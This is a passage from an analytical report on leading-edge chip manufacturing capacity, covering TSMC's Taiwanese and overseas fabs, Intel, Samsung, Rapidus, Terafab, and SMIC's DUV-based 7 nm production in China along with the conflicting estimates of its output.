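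Combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity is more stable, because conversion mostly shifts capacity from one node to the other. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC itself combined the two when it told customers that this capacity would grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it in five years. A separate figure for 2 nm still makes sense if it is dated, because that capacity is changing from month to month.

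TSMC can move orders between matching phases fairly quickly, but the conversion at Fab 15B takes about a year, and building a new fab takes several years. An estimate of how much 3 nm output TSMC could reach in an emergency should therefore include a time frame.

Company-wide capacity doesn't show these changes. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC planned for 17–18 million wafers in 2026, the same as in 2025, in a year when 2 nm went from almost nothing to tens of thousands of wafers a month. If both are true, capacity for other processes must have shrunk.

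### The building programme

In July 2026, TSMC said its building programme in Taiwan covered 13 fabs over several years. Some will make leading-edge wafers and others will do advanced packaging, but TSMC has not listed the fabs or said how many there are of each type. Press reports and company statements identify ten wafer fabs that were not yet equipped in mid-2026: two phases at Fab 20, two at Fab 22, four at Fab 25 and two new 3 nm fabs in Tainan. If all ten are among the 13, the other three would be packaging plants.

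The total also doesn't reliably show changes in the plan. In October, TSMC announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan but still gave the number of Taiwanese fabs as 13. Counts of its worldwide projects vary as well. 张 reports nearly 25 projects, but in the transcript in the same article, Wei says nearly 20 fabs are under construction. The lower number fits better with the 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad that Wei also mentioned.

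The first of the new Tainan fabs should begin volume production in the first half of 2027. It appears to be the phase 9 fab described by Global Semi Research, which expected equipment to arrive in the first quarter of that year and the fab to reach its full output of 25,000 wafers a month a year later. According to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), the additional fab should follow in the first half of 2028.

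That second date is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement. In Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), Wei said a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to begin mass production. TSMC had therefore probably prepared for the extra fab well before announcing it. Global Semi Research had already described three further 3 nm phases in January, and expected a staff shortage to delay them until 2028.

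TrendForce reports that all five phases of Fab 22, a 2 nm site, should be fully operational by the fourth quarter of 2027, but TSMC may need more capacity than that. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC aims to increase its 2 nm and A16 capacity by 70% a year through 2028. Starting from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, capacity would reach about 150,000 by the end of 2027 and 260,000 by the end of 2028. Five phases at Fab 22 and two at Fab 20 would make 175,000 wafers a month if each phase made 25,000, or 245,000 if each made 35,000. To reach 260,000, TSMC would need even larger phases or more sites. It has considered building 2 nm fabs in Tainan, subject to an environmental review.

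TSMC is spending far more than before to carry out these plans. It raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and confirmed the higher range in October. That is about a quarter of the nearly $240 billion that Tom's Hardware says TSMC spent on expansion over the previous ten years. For 2027, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected an average of $75 billion, according to 张. These budgets cover the whole world and include packaging and older processes, so only part of the money goes to Taiwan's leading-edge fabs.

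### Where TSMC does its research

TSMC develops new processes mainly in Hsinchu, where its Global R&D Center stands beside Fab 20. Central research creates new logic and packaging technologies, while work at individual fabs improves processes already in use. TSMC spent NT$246 billion (about $8 billion) on research in 2025, which was 6.5% of revenue and 21% more than in 2024.

Building a new fab beside the research centre lets the engineers who developed a process work on its first production lines. TSMC also runs a programme that brings research and factory staff together. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says the programme has made transferring technology between fabs 20% faster than it was for 3 nm.

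TSMC's A14 process is already well advanced. In July 2026, about two years before volume production, TSMC reported a yield close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory circuit. Chipmakers test new processes on such circuits because their dense, regular pattern makes faults easy to find. Large AI processors will have lower yields at the same defect density, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect.

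### Who owns TSMC

No shareholder controls TSMC. The largest entry in its share register, at 20.49% in December 2025, is for depositary receipts, which are certificates that trade in New York and represent shares held by a bank. This stake therefore belongs to many investors rather than one American owner. TSMC lists Taiwan's National Development Fund, a government investment fund, as the next largest holder.

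| Shareholder | Share of TSMC |
|---|---|
| Depositary receipts (many investors) | 20.49% |
| National Development Fund, Taiwan | 6.38% |
| Government of Singapore | 2.08% |
| Norges Bank, Norway's central bank | 1.81% |
| Yuanta Taiwan Top 50 fund | 1.61% |

Taiwan's government holds one of the ten seats on TSMC's board through its National Development Fund, and seven of the other directors are independent, so it can't direct the company through its shares. It can still influence TSMC, which needs government approval for some production abroad, such as the plan to make 3 nm chips in Japan, and leases most of the land under its Taiwanese fabs from public bodies.

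TSMC is the only Taiwanese foundry that makes chips at 7 nm or below. The most advanced process at United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), the island's second-largest foundry, is 14 nm. Vanguard International Semiconductor makes chips on much older processes. At the end of 2025, TSMC owned 27.55% of Vanguard and the National Development Fund owned 16.25%, though TSMC sold some of its Vanguard shares in the second quarter of 2026.

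## Leading-edge fabs in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Europe

Outside Taiwan and China, only the United States, South Korea and Ireland had leading-edge logic fabs in volume production at the end of 2026. TSMC, Intel and Samsung own all of them. Japan has a pilot line, and two companies plan to start volume production there in 2027 and 2028.

The first table covers fabs that already make chips in volume. C again marks information from the company, and E marks an outside estimate.

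| Country | Site | Owner | Processes | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fab 21 phase 1, Phoenix | TSMC | 4 nm (C) | 20,000–30,000 (E) |
| United States | Fab 52, Chandler, Arizona | Intel | 18A (C) | About 40,000 once full (E) |
| United States | Hillsboro, Oregon | Intel | 18A (C) | Not published |
| South Korea | Hwaseong | Samsung | 3 nm (C); 2 nm (E) | 2 nm: about 21,000 (E) |
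| South Korea | Pyeongtaek | Samsung | 5 nm (C); 4 nm (E) | Not published |
| Ireland | Fab 34, Leixlip | Intel | Intel 4 and Intel 3 (C) | Not published |

The second table covers fabs that companies are building or have only announced.

| Country | Site | Owner | Process | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fab 21 phase 2, Phoenix | TSMC | 3 nm (C) | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 (C) |
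| United States | Fab 21 phases 3 and 4 | TSMC | 2 nm and A16 (E) | Under construction (E) |
| United States | Further plants in Phoenix | TSMC | 2 nm and finer (C) | Announced without dates (C) |
| United States | Taylor, Texas | Samsung | 2 nm (C) | Start of operations planned for 2026 (C) |
| United States | New Albany, Ohio | Intel | Not settled | First fab due in 2030 or 2031 (C) |
| United States | Terafab, Grimes County, Texas | SpaceX and Tesla | Not settled | Permits filed (E) |
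| Japan | IIM-1, Chitose | Rapidus | 2 nm (C) | Pilot line running; volume production planned for 2027 (C) |
| Japan | Fab 23 phase 2, Kumamoto | TSMC | 3 nm (C) | Production due in 2028 (C) |

### TSMC in Arizona

Fab 21 in Phoenix is TSMC's only leading-edge site outside Taiwan. Its first phase entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to company remarks posted on the industry forum SemiWiki. It makes 4 nm chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that its capacity was due to grow 1.8 times during 2026.

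TSMC has not said what level that growth started from. In 2020 it planned a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, and in 2022 it said its first two Arizona fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. The table's range of 20,000–30,000 for phase 1 fits both plans. An average phase of Fab 18 in Tainan probably makes at least 30,000 wafers a month.

Apple, Nvidia and AMD are among the site's customers. In October 2025, Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made in Phoenix, but those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC plans to add packaging plants in Arizona.

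The second phase is ahead of TSMC's 2024 schedule, which had production beginning in 2028. By April 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) put the start of production in the second half of 2027, and in October Wei narrowed this to the third quarter. The building is complete and TSMC is installing the equipment, so this date is more reliable than those for later phases. Tom's Hardware lists phases 3 and 4 as under construction and expects 2 nm production at phase 3 "later this decade".

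TSMC's plans beyond these four phases are much less definite. The $100 billion it added in July 2026 brought its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) counts eight plants in the earlier plans and says the campus could reach ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants. That total assumes that all four new plants are wafer fabs. But the "four or more" new plants include packaging, so TSMC would have to build more than four to reach ten wafer fabs. Wei gave no schedule, and TSMC told analysts that timing would depend on the market and customer demand.

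Producing abroad also costs TSMC more. 张 reports that the company expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3–4 points over the next few years as more American fabs start up. TSMC's revenue was $122.4 billion in 2025, and the company forecast growth of about 44% for 2026, so 2 points would be about $3.5 billion. TSMC can easily afford this at its current margins, but a company with thinner margins would find it harder to spread production across several countries.

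The US government has supported the Phoenix site with grants of up to $6.6 billion. It received no TSMC shares in return.

### Intel in Arizona and Oregon

Intel's newest process, 18A, is its first with gate-all-around transistors. It also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as TSMC's A16 does. Intel (2026) reports that 18A is in high-volume production in Arizona and Oregon. Intel also develops its processes at the Oregon site, so some of the machines there are used for experiments rather than production.

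Tom's Hardware puts the full capacity of Fab 52, Intel's main 18A plant, at around 40,000 wafers a month but gives no source. That is less than half of TSMC's estimated 2 nm capacity at the end of 2026, and Fab 52 may not have reached full capacity yet.

Intel's revenue suggests that the fab was far from full in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that processes using EUV brought in 10–20% of Intel's wafer revenue that year. Even 20% of the foundry division's total revenue would be only about $3.6 billion. If each wafer brought in $15,000–20,000, Intel would have made 15,000–20,000 EUV wafers a month in Arizona, Oregon and Ireland combined. This estimate is rough because Intel's product divisions buy most of these wafers at unpublished internal prices.

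In its remarks on the second quarter of 2026, Intel (2026) said that 18A output had since increased "meaningfully" and that yields were ahead of expectations, but gave no figures for either. It was using the process for Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake, two families of PC processors, and starting production of several other chips. According to Hsiao (2026), Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40% by October.

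That loss equals about 28% of the foundry division's third-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. Demand was not the main constraint. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that sales of data-centre and AI chips rose 78% in a year and that Intel's immediate priority was to make more Xeon server processors.

Intel is also building two fabs in Ohio but has slowed the work. In early 2025 it expected the first to begin operating in 2030 or 2031.

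### Intel's outside customers

Intel has wanted for years to manufacture other companies' designs, but its fabs still mainly make Intel's own chips. Its foundry division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, of which $307 million, or less than 2%, came from outside customers. Tom's Hardware reports that those customers mainly ordered advanced packaging, so very little of that outside revenue was for leading-edge wafers.

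The outside share was probably larger in the third quarter of 2026. Blackwood reports that Intel excluded $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from its consolidated revenue. If all of these were foundry sales, about $0.4 billion came from outside, more than in the whole of 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that Intel won many new customers, because orders from Altera, a maker of programmable chips, have counted as external revenue since Intel sold a majority of the company in 2025.

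Microsoft and Amazon announced in 2024 that they would have chips made on 18A. Intel has since put more of its hopes in the next process, 14A. In April, Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026) said that several customers were evaluating 14A and that early design commitments should come between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. In October 2026, Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, the set of files and rules that chip designers need. Intel named no new high-volume outside customer for 14A in its results that month.

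Intel still had time to meet its own target, and companies often keep such agreements secret. But customers that commit to a design have not yet ordered wafers, and they need years to finish and test a new chip. With 14A, Intel could therefore become a second supplier to Nvidia or AMD later in the decade, but it is not a replacement for TSMC in 2027.

Intel is preparing with ASML to use high-NA EUV and may do so before TSMC. Wei denies that waiting until 2030 puts TSMC at a disadvantage. The newer machines alone would not make Intel's process cheaper or better.

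### The US government's stake in Intel

The US government became one of Intel's largest shareholders in August 2025. It agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). This was below the market price. All $8.9 billion came from support the government had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

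The stake gives the government little formal power. BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel* reports that the government has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters. The government also holds a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%.

The warrant discourages Intel from selling control of its fabs. By April 2026 the government's shares were worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). That is roughly $83 a share. If Intel gave up control while its shares were near that price, the government could use the warrant to buy new shares for about a quarter of their value, at the other shareholders' expense.

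The often-quoted figure of 9.9% for the US government's stake in Intel is probably out of date. Intel has issued many new shares since the agreement, including in a $23 billion public offering in 2026. Its third-quarter profit and earnings per share imply about 5.4–5.5 billion shares. If the government still held 433.3 million shares at that point, its stake had fallen to about 8%.

The US government's influence over Intel may exceed its voting rights. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* reports that Intel's chief executive went to the government about the sale beforehand. Intel and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

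### Samsung in South Korea

Samsung's leading-edge logic lines are at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Samsung began making 7 nm chips with EUV at Hwaseong in 2018 and opened a dedicated EUV line there in 2020. In June 2022 it began making 3 nm chips there with gate-all-around transistors, more than three years before TSMC introduced them at 2 nm. Samsung also added an EUV line for 5 nm chips at Pyeongtaek. It began volume production of 2 nm chips in late 2025, starting with its own Exynos 2600 phone processor.

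Samsung's early start did not win it the market. Qualcomm moved its top phone processors from Samsung to TSMC in 2022, and Google did the same with its Tensor chips in 2025. Low yield was a large part of Samsung's difficulty. Korean press reports put its 2 nm yield at 50–60% in late 2025, but Samsung publishes no figure. The yield for a small phone chip is also a poor guide to how many large AI chips would work.

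Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, forecast in late 2025 that Samsung's 2 nm capacity would reach about 21,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The figure in the table is this forecast, which would give Samsung about a quarter of TSMC's 2 nm capacity.

South Korea's much larger total is mostly memory. Samsung makes DRAM and NAND at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek beside its logic lines, and a new building at Pyeongtaek can house either kind of production. It is therefore almost impossible to infer logic capacity from figures for the whole site. SK Hynix, the country's other large chipmaker, makes no leading-edge logic. For HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, it buys the base die (the logic chip at the bottom of each stack) from TSMC.

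Samsung makes its own HBM4 base dies on its 4 nm process, so some of its leading-edge wafers go into memory products. An analyst who assumes that all of Samsung's leading-edge wafers become processors will overestimate its processor output.

Samsung's memory business also competes with its foundry business for investment. On TSMC's July call, Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, compared with 67.7% for TSMC. Samsung's foundry business earns less than TSMC's, so Samsung had a strong reason in 2026 to fill new cleanrooms with memory equipment. Its memory profits would also let it pay for a foundry expansion if it won enough customers.

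South Korea's government doesn't control Samsung. The National Pension Service, the country's public pension fund, owns roughly 7–8% of the shares, while Samsung affiliates and the founding Lee family together hold about a fifth.

### Samsung in Texas

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, near Austin, in 2021 and planned to make 4 nm chips there. It later delayed the project and switched to 2 nm. In December 2024 the US government awarded Samsung up to $4.7 billion in grants, about a quarter less than it had offered earlier that year, after Samsung reduced its plans. The government took no shares in the company. Samsung's older fab in Austin makes chips at 14 nm and above, so it does not count as leading-edge.

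The Taylor plant had trouble finding customers until July 2025, when Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033. Musk identified Tesla as the customer and said Taylor would make the AI6 chip, which Tesla designed for cars and robots. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, though Musk said the actual orders would probably be several times larger. By comparison, TSMC earned $10.1 billion from 3 nm wafers in a single quarter of 2026.

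In October 2025, Samsung listed the timely start of operations at Taylor among its goals for 2026. Starting operations can mean running the first test wafers, so even if Samsung met this goal, Taylor would probably have added few finished chips to US output by the end of 2026.

Samsung's other outside customers include Groq, an American designer of AI chips that chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023, and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, which chose 2 nm in 2024. Neither buys anywhere near the volume that Apple or Nvidia buys from TSMC.

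### Terafab

Terafab is a chip plant that Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla want to build in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. It would supply chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* (Kite, 2026) reports that the state announced the project in August 2026, with 3,000 jobs in the first phase.

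In December, Terafab was at the very start of construction. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) announces a ground-breaking in its headline, but its summary describes only permit filings and the opening of the construction window. Wei estimates three to five years from the start of construction to mass production, so Terafab could begin volume production between late 2029 and late 2031, though Musk's companies have never run a leading-edge fab.

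Terafab's announced budget of $16.8 billion is also small for a leading-edge plant. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25–35 billion. The first phase may be a smaller line, or the budget may exclude some of the equipment. Texas is contributing a $30 million grant (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*).

Zhang also describes a SpaceX filing with US securities regulators, which is firmer evidence than Musk's public remarks. According to the filing, SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on a general framework but must still negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending. Intel joined in April 2026 and should contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging. By the end of 2026, Terafab had a site, a partner and a first budget, but no firm commitment to any amount of capacity.

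TSMC may also take part in Terafab. In October Wei confirmed talks about using some of the fab's capacity. He said TSMC would have to run the fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, but left open who would own it. A week earlier, Musk had said his own companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC could sublease part of it.

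The two positions may be compatible. TSMC could meet Wei's condition by leasing a separate building and running it alone, while Musk's companies operated the rest. Sharing a production line would be much harder. Musk wants to start with standard machines, modify them to process more wafers, and build custom equipment wherever production slows down (박, 2026, *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*). Chipmakers worry that such close involvement would let a customer learn their methods and become a competitor, though Wei did not give this as his reason.

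TSMC is considering its own expansion in Texas and has sent teams to evaluate it, but has not chosen a site. A map of US fabs should therefore show Terafab as one planned site, without adding a TSMC plant in Texas or counting Intel's role as extra Intel capacity.

### Rapidus in Hokkaido

Rapidus is building its first fab, IIM-1, in Chitose, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido. It started a pilot line there in April 2025 and made working 2 nm transistors that July, using technology it developed with IBM. It plans volume production for 2027. Until then the site counts as a development line, even though its process is called 2 nm, like TSMC's newest.

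Rapidus hopes to compete on speed. In an ordinary fab, some machines process 25 wafers at once, so wafers wait for the rest of their batch. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, wants to process wafers one at a time at every step. Tom's Hardware reports that this could shorten production considerably but would use the machines less efficiently. The method would suit customers who need small numbers of chips quickly better than those ordering hundreds of thousands of wafers, who would care more about the cost of each wafer.

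Rapidus depends on the Japanese state far more than Intel depends on the American one. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $11 billion) in support by early 2026. In February 2026, Rapidus announced ¥267.6 billion of new equity, with ¥100 billion from the government through a public agency and the rest from 32 companies. Its original shareholders include Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank. The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions.

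Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI chips, agreed in 2023 to work with Rapidus on 2 nm designs. Such partnerships help Rapidus test its process. Large orders will depend on its yields, which Rapidus can prove only in volume production.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips and is not leading-edge. The second fab, which has not yet produced any wafers, will be leading-edge because TSMC changed its plan from 7 nm-class chips, which count as "advanced", to 3 nm chips.

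Reports of its progress conflict. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware listed construction as stalled. In October, Wei said the 3 nm plan was progressing well and that volume production should begin in 2028. His statement deserves more weight because it is newer and comes from the company building the fab. The two accounts may also describe different stages, since TSMC would have had to redesign the plant for 3 nm equipment before continuing.

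TSMC owns most of the subsidiary that runs the Kumamoto site, and Sony, Denso and Toyota hold minority stakes. Japan's government has subsidized both fabs but owns no shares in the subsidiary.

### Europe and Israel

Europe's only leading-edge fab is Intel's Fab 34 in Leixlip, near Dublin. It began volume production with Intel 4 in September 2023 and later added Intel 3, an improved version. Both processes use EUV and fall roughly between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm generations. Intel makes Xeon server processors with Intel 3 and was trying to increase their supply in late 2026, so the Irish site's output matters. The fab mainly makes Intel's own products, and European chip designers cannot easily move their orders there from TSMC.

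Intel had also planned two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, but cancelled them in July 2025.

TSMC's plant in Dresden does not count as leading-edge under the 5 nm cutoff. It will make 28, 22, 16 and 12 nm chips for cars and industry, and TSMC discusses it as part of its strategy for mature nodes. However, the 16 and 12 nm processes use FinFET transistors, so the plant would count as "advanced-node" under the US export rules. The plant is a joint venture in which TSMC owns 70% and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each.

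Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, is close to leading-edge but counts only as advanced because of the process it uses, Intel 7, which Intel called a 10 nm process until renaming it in 2021. Intel 7 uses DUV lithography and fits about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, close to the density of TSMC's first 7 nm process. Intel began building a second fab beside Fab 28 for newer processes, but stopped expanding the site in 2024.

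## China's advanced fabs and how much they make

China's chipmakers have no EUV machines for production, so they make their most advanced logic chips with DUV, as Intel does in Israel. SMIC has shipped 7 nm-class chips since about 2022. Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, was preparing its first 7 nm line in 2026. Both companies' processes fall short of the 5 nm cutoff for leading-edge logic. One estimate of how much they made at the turn of 2026 is below 20,000 wafers a month, and another is 45,000.

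### Where the plants are

SMIC doesn't describe any of its facilities as "advanced", according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, so information about where it makes advanced chips comes from unnamed people in the industry. They say SMIC first made 7 nm-class chips in Shanghai. Liang Mong-Song, its co-chief executive, then guided the company in copying the process to its Beijing plants.

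Hua Hong's 7 nm line is at Fab 6 in Shanghai, which belongs to its foundry business Huali and otherwise makes 22 nm and 28 nm chips. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, bases its account of the 7 nm process on four people. Huawei helped develop the process, and the Chinese chip designer Biren was using the line for a prototype.

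| Site | Owner | Advanced process | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC plants, Shanghai | SMIC | 7 nm-class | Volume production |
| SMIC plants, Beijing | SMIC | 7 nm-class | Copying the Shanghai process; volume unknown |
| Fab 6, Shanghai | Huali (Hua Hong) | 7 nm | Test production in March 2026; a few thousand wafers a month planned by year-end |

Hua Hong's line probably added little to Chinese output in 2026. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. In July, 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Several Huawei-linked companies in southern China are also preparing to make advanced chips.

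### How DUV machines reach 7 nm

A DUV machine can't print the finest wires of N+3, SMIC's best process, in one exposure. Those wires repeat every 32.5 nm. With λ/NA at 143 nm and k₁ at its theoretical minimum of 0.25, the narrowest line the machine can print is about 36 nm wide, and lines and gaps of that width repeat every 72 nm. Doubling the number of lines would reduce the spacing to 36 nm, which is still too wide.

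SMIC therefore uses self-aligned quadruple patterning on the tightest layers. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out how it produces the fins of N+3's transistors. The fab prints temporary lines 128 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. These walls are 64 nm apart, and repeating the procedure on them leaves lines 32 nm apart.

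The quadrupling itself needs only one exposure, but it produces long parallel lines that the fab must cut to length with further exposures. Less regular layers may need several masks from the start. A layer with three exposures takes about three times as long on the lithography machine as a layer with one, so a fab needs more machines to process the same number of wafers. The extra coating and etching steps also take up other equipment.

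Misalignment between exposures also lowers the yield. The DUV machines that ASML may sell to China align exposures to within 1.5 nm, while its best machines achieve less than 1 nm, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. On a wire about 16 nm wide, a 1.5 nm error is 9% of the width.

SMIC publishes no yields. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights whom 3DTested quotes, expects N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its closely spaced wires. The problem is worst for large AI chips. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of working dies is roughly

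Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%, which is an assumption and not a measurement. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei's newest AI chip uses dies of about 400 mm², down from 665 mm² in the previous model. In this example, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

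### What the Kirin 9030 teardown found

The best physical evidence about N+3 comes from the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the process in the chip and found it much less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner's team at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut through the chip and compared it with a MediaTek phone processor made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process.

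| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing between gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |

A standard cell is the basic block from which designers lay out logic. Both dimensions of SMIC's cell shrank by about 9.5% from N+2 to N+3, which reduces its area by 18%. By these measures, N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, although TSMC uses EUV for some N6 layers and SMIC uses none.

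SMIC's N+3 has a transistor density 38% below that of Intel's 18A, Tom's Hardware reports, even though its wire spacing is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest PC chips, which are made on 18A. 18A can space the wires on the front of the wafer further apart because its power wiring is on the back. N+3 has about half the density of TSMC's N3P, with 113 million transistors per square millimetre against 224 million.

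The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phone processors of three years earlier. Its energy efficiency is further behind. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, so it does more than five times as much per watt. Both Huawei's core design and the manufacturing process contribute to that difference.

A teardown can't show how many wafers SMIC starts, or how many of its dies fail, because every chip in a finished phone has already passed its tests.

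### SMIC's owners and results

SMIC is listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The state-owned Datang group has been its largest shareholder in recent years, with about 14%, and state investment funds own parts of several SMIC fabs directly. About 34% of SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 went to the co-owners of its subsidiaries, by 凤凰网's calculation in *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). Hua Hong, a listed foundry company, also has a state-owned parent. It finished buying 97.5% of Huali in September, according to Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*.

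SMIC's fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second quarter and 95.8% a year earlier, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Quarterly revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, and the gross margin reached 29.9%. SMIC expected revenue to grow another 4–6% in the fourth quarter and its gross margin to fall to 26–28%.

Most of this business is in older chips. SMIC's monthly capacity of 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers. 凤凰网 puts its average revenue at about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or roughly $2,270 per 12-inch equivalent, which is less than a third of TSMC's average. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that SMIC had 5.4% of foundry revenue in the second quarter, against Samsung's 5.9%. Those shares cover sales across all processes,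 however, and SMIC has no equivalent of Samsung's 2 nm line.

### Estimates of advanced capacity

The lowest estimate, from February 2026, is that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of "relatively advanced" chips. Two people gave Nikkei Asia the figure, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised Nikkei's article that month.

In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) give a much higher figure and call it conservative. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported a target close to that figure.

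| Source | Date | What the figure describes | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | Output of advanced chips in China | Under 20,000 |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | National goal for one to two years later | 100,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| CSIS | 2025 | Target for the end of 2025 | 50,000 |

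The table assumes that Nikkei's figures are monthly, though the article never gives a time unit. If they were annual, they would be far too low. A 12-inch wafer fits about 500 dies the size of the Kirin 9030, so 20,000 wafers would yield about 10 million chips even if every die worked. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and SMIC also makes AI chips.

### Why the estimates differ

Wafer size probably doesn't explain the difference, even though 45,000 is exactly 2.25 times 20,000, the ratio between the areas of a 12-inch and an 8-inch wafer. The SemiAnalysis figure appears to be in 12-inch wafers, because Patel and colleagues estimate that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. At 665 mm² per die, 20,000 wafers have room for about 2 million dies if they are 12-inch, but fewer than 1 million if they are 8-inch. If Nikkei's figure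 were in 8-inch equivalents, the true difference would be even larger.

The difference in which plants are counted doesn't explain the gap either. Nikkei's figure covers all of China and the SemiAnalysis figure covers only SMIC, so Nikkei's should be higher.

Nikkei's sources may have counted only N+3 as "advanced" and left out older 7 nm production, which could explain the gap. The article describes the chips as having "seven- or even five-nanometer" performance, which suggests a broader definition, but the people quoted may still have used the narrower one.

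The difference between capacity and output is a more promising explanation, but SMIC's high utilisation limits how much it can explain. In the second quarter of 2026, 6.3% of SMIC's capacity was idle, equal to about 31,000 12-inch wafers a month across the company. If the advanced lines could make 45,000 wafers a month but made only 20,000, they would account for more than 80% of that idle capacity, even though chip designers were competing to use them. By the third quarter, SMIC's total idle capacity was only about 13,000 wafers a month.

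This check works only if SMIC includes its advanced lines in the capacity it reports. The company may leave out machines it has installed but not yet approved for production, in which case SemiAnalysis could be counting equipment that neither SMIC nor Nikkei's sources would count.

Timing may matter more, because the SemiAnalysis figure for the end of 2025 was a forecast made that September and the CSIS figure was a target, while Nikkei's sources were describing production after that date. SMIC may have expanded more slowly than outsiders expected. Wafers also take months to finish, so output in February would partly reflect the smaller capacity of the previous autumn.

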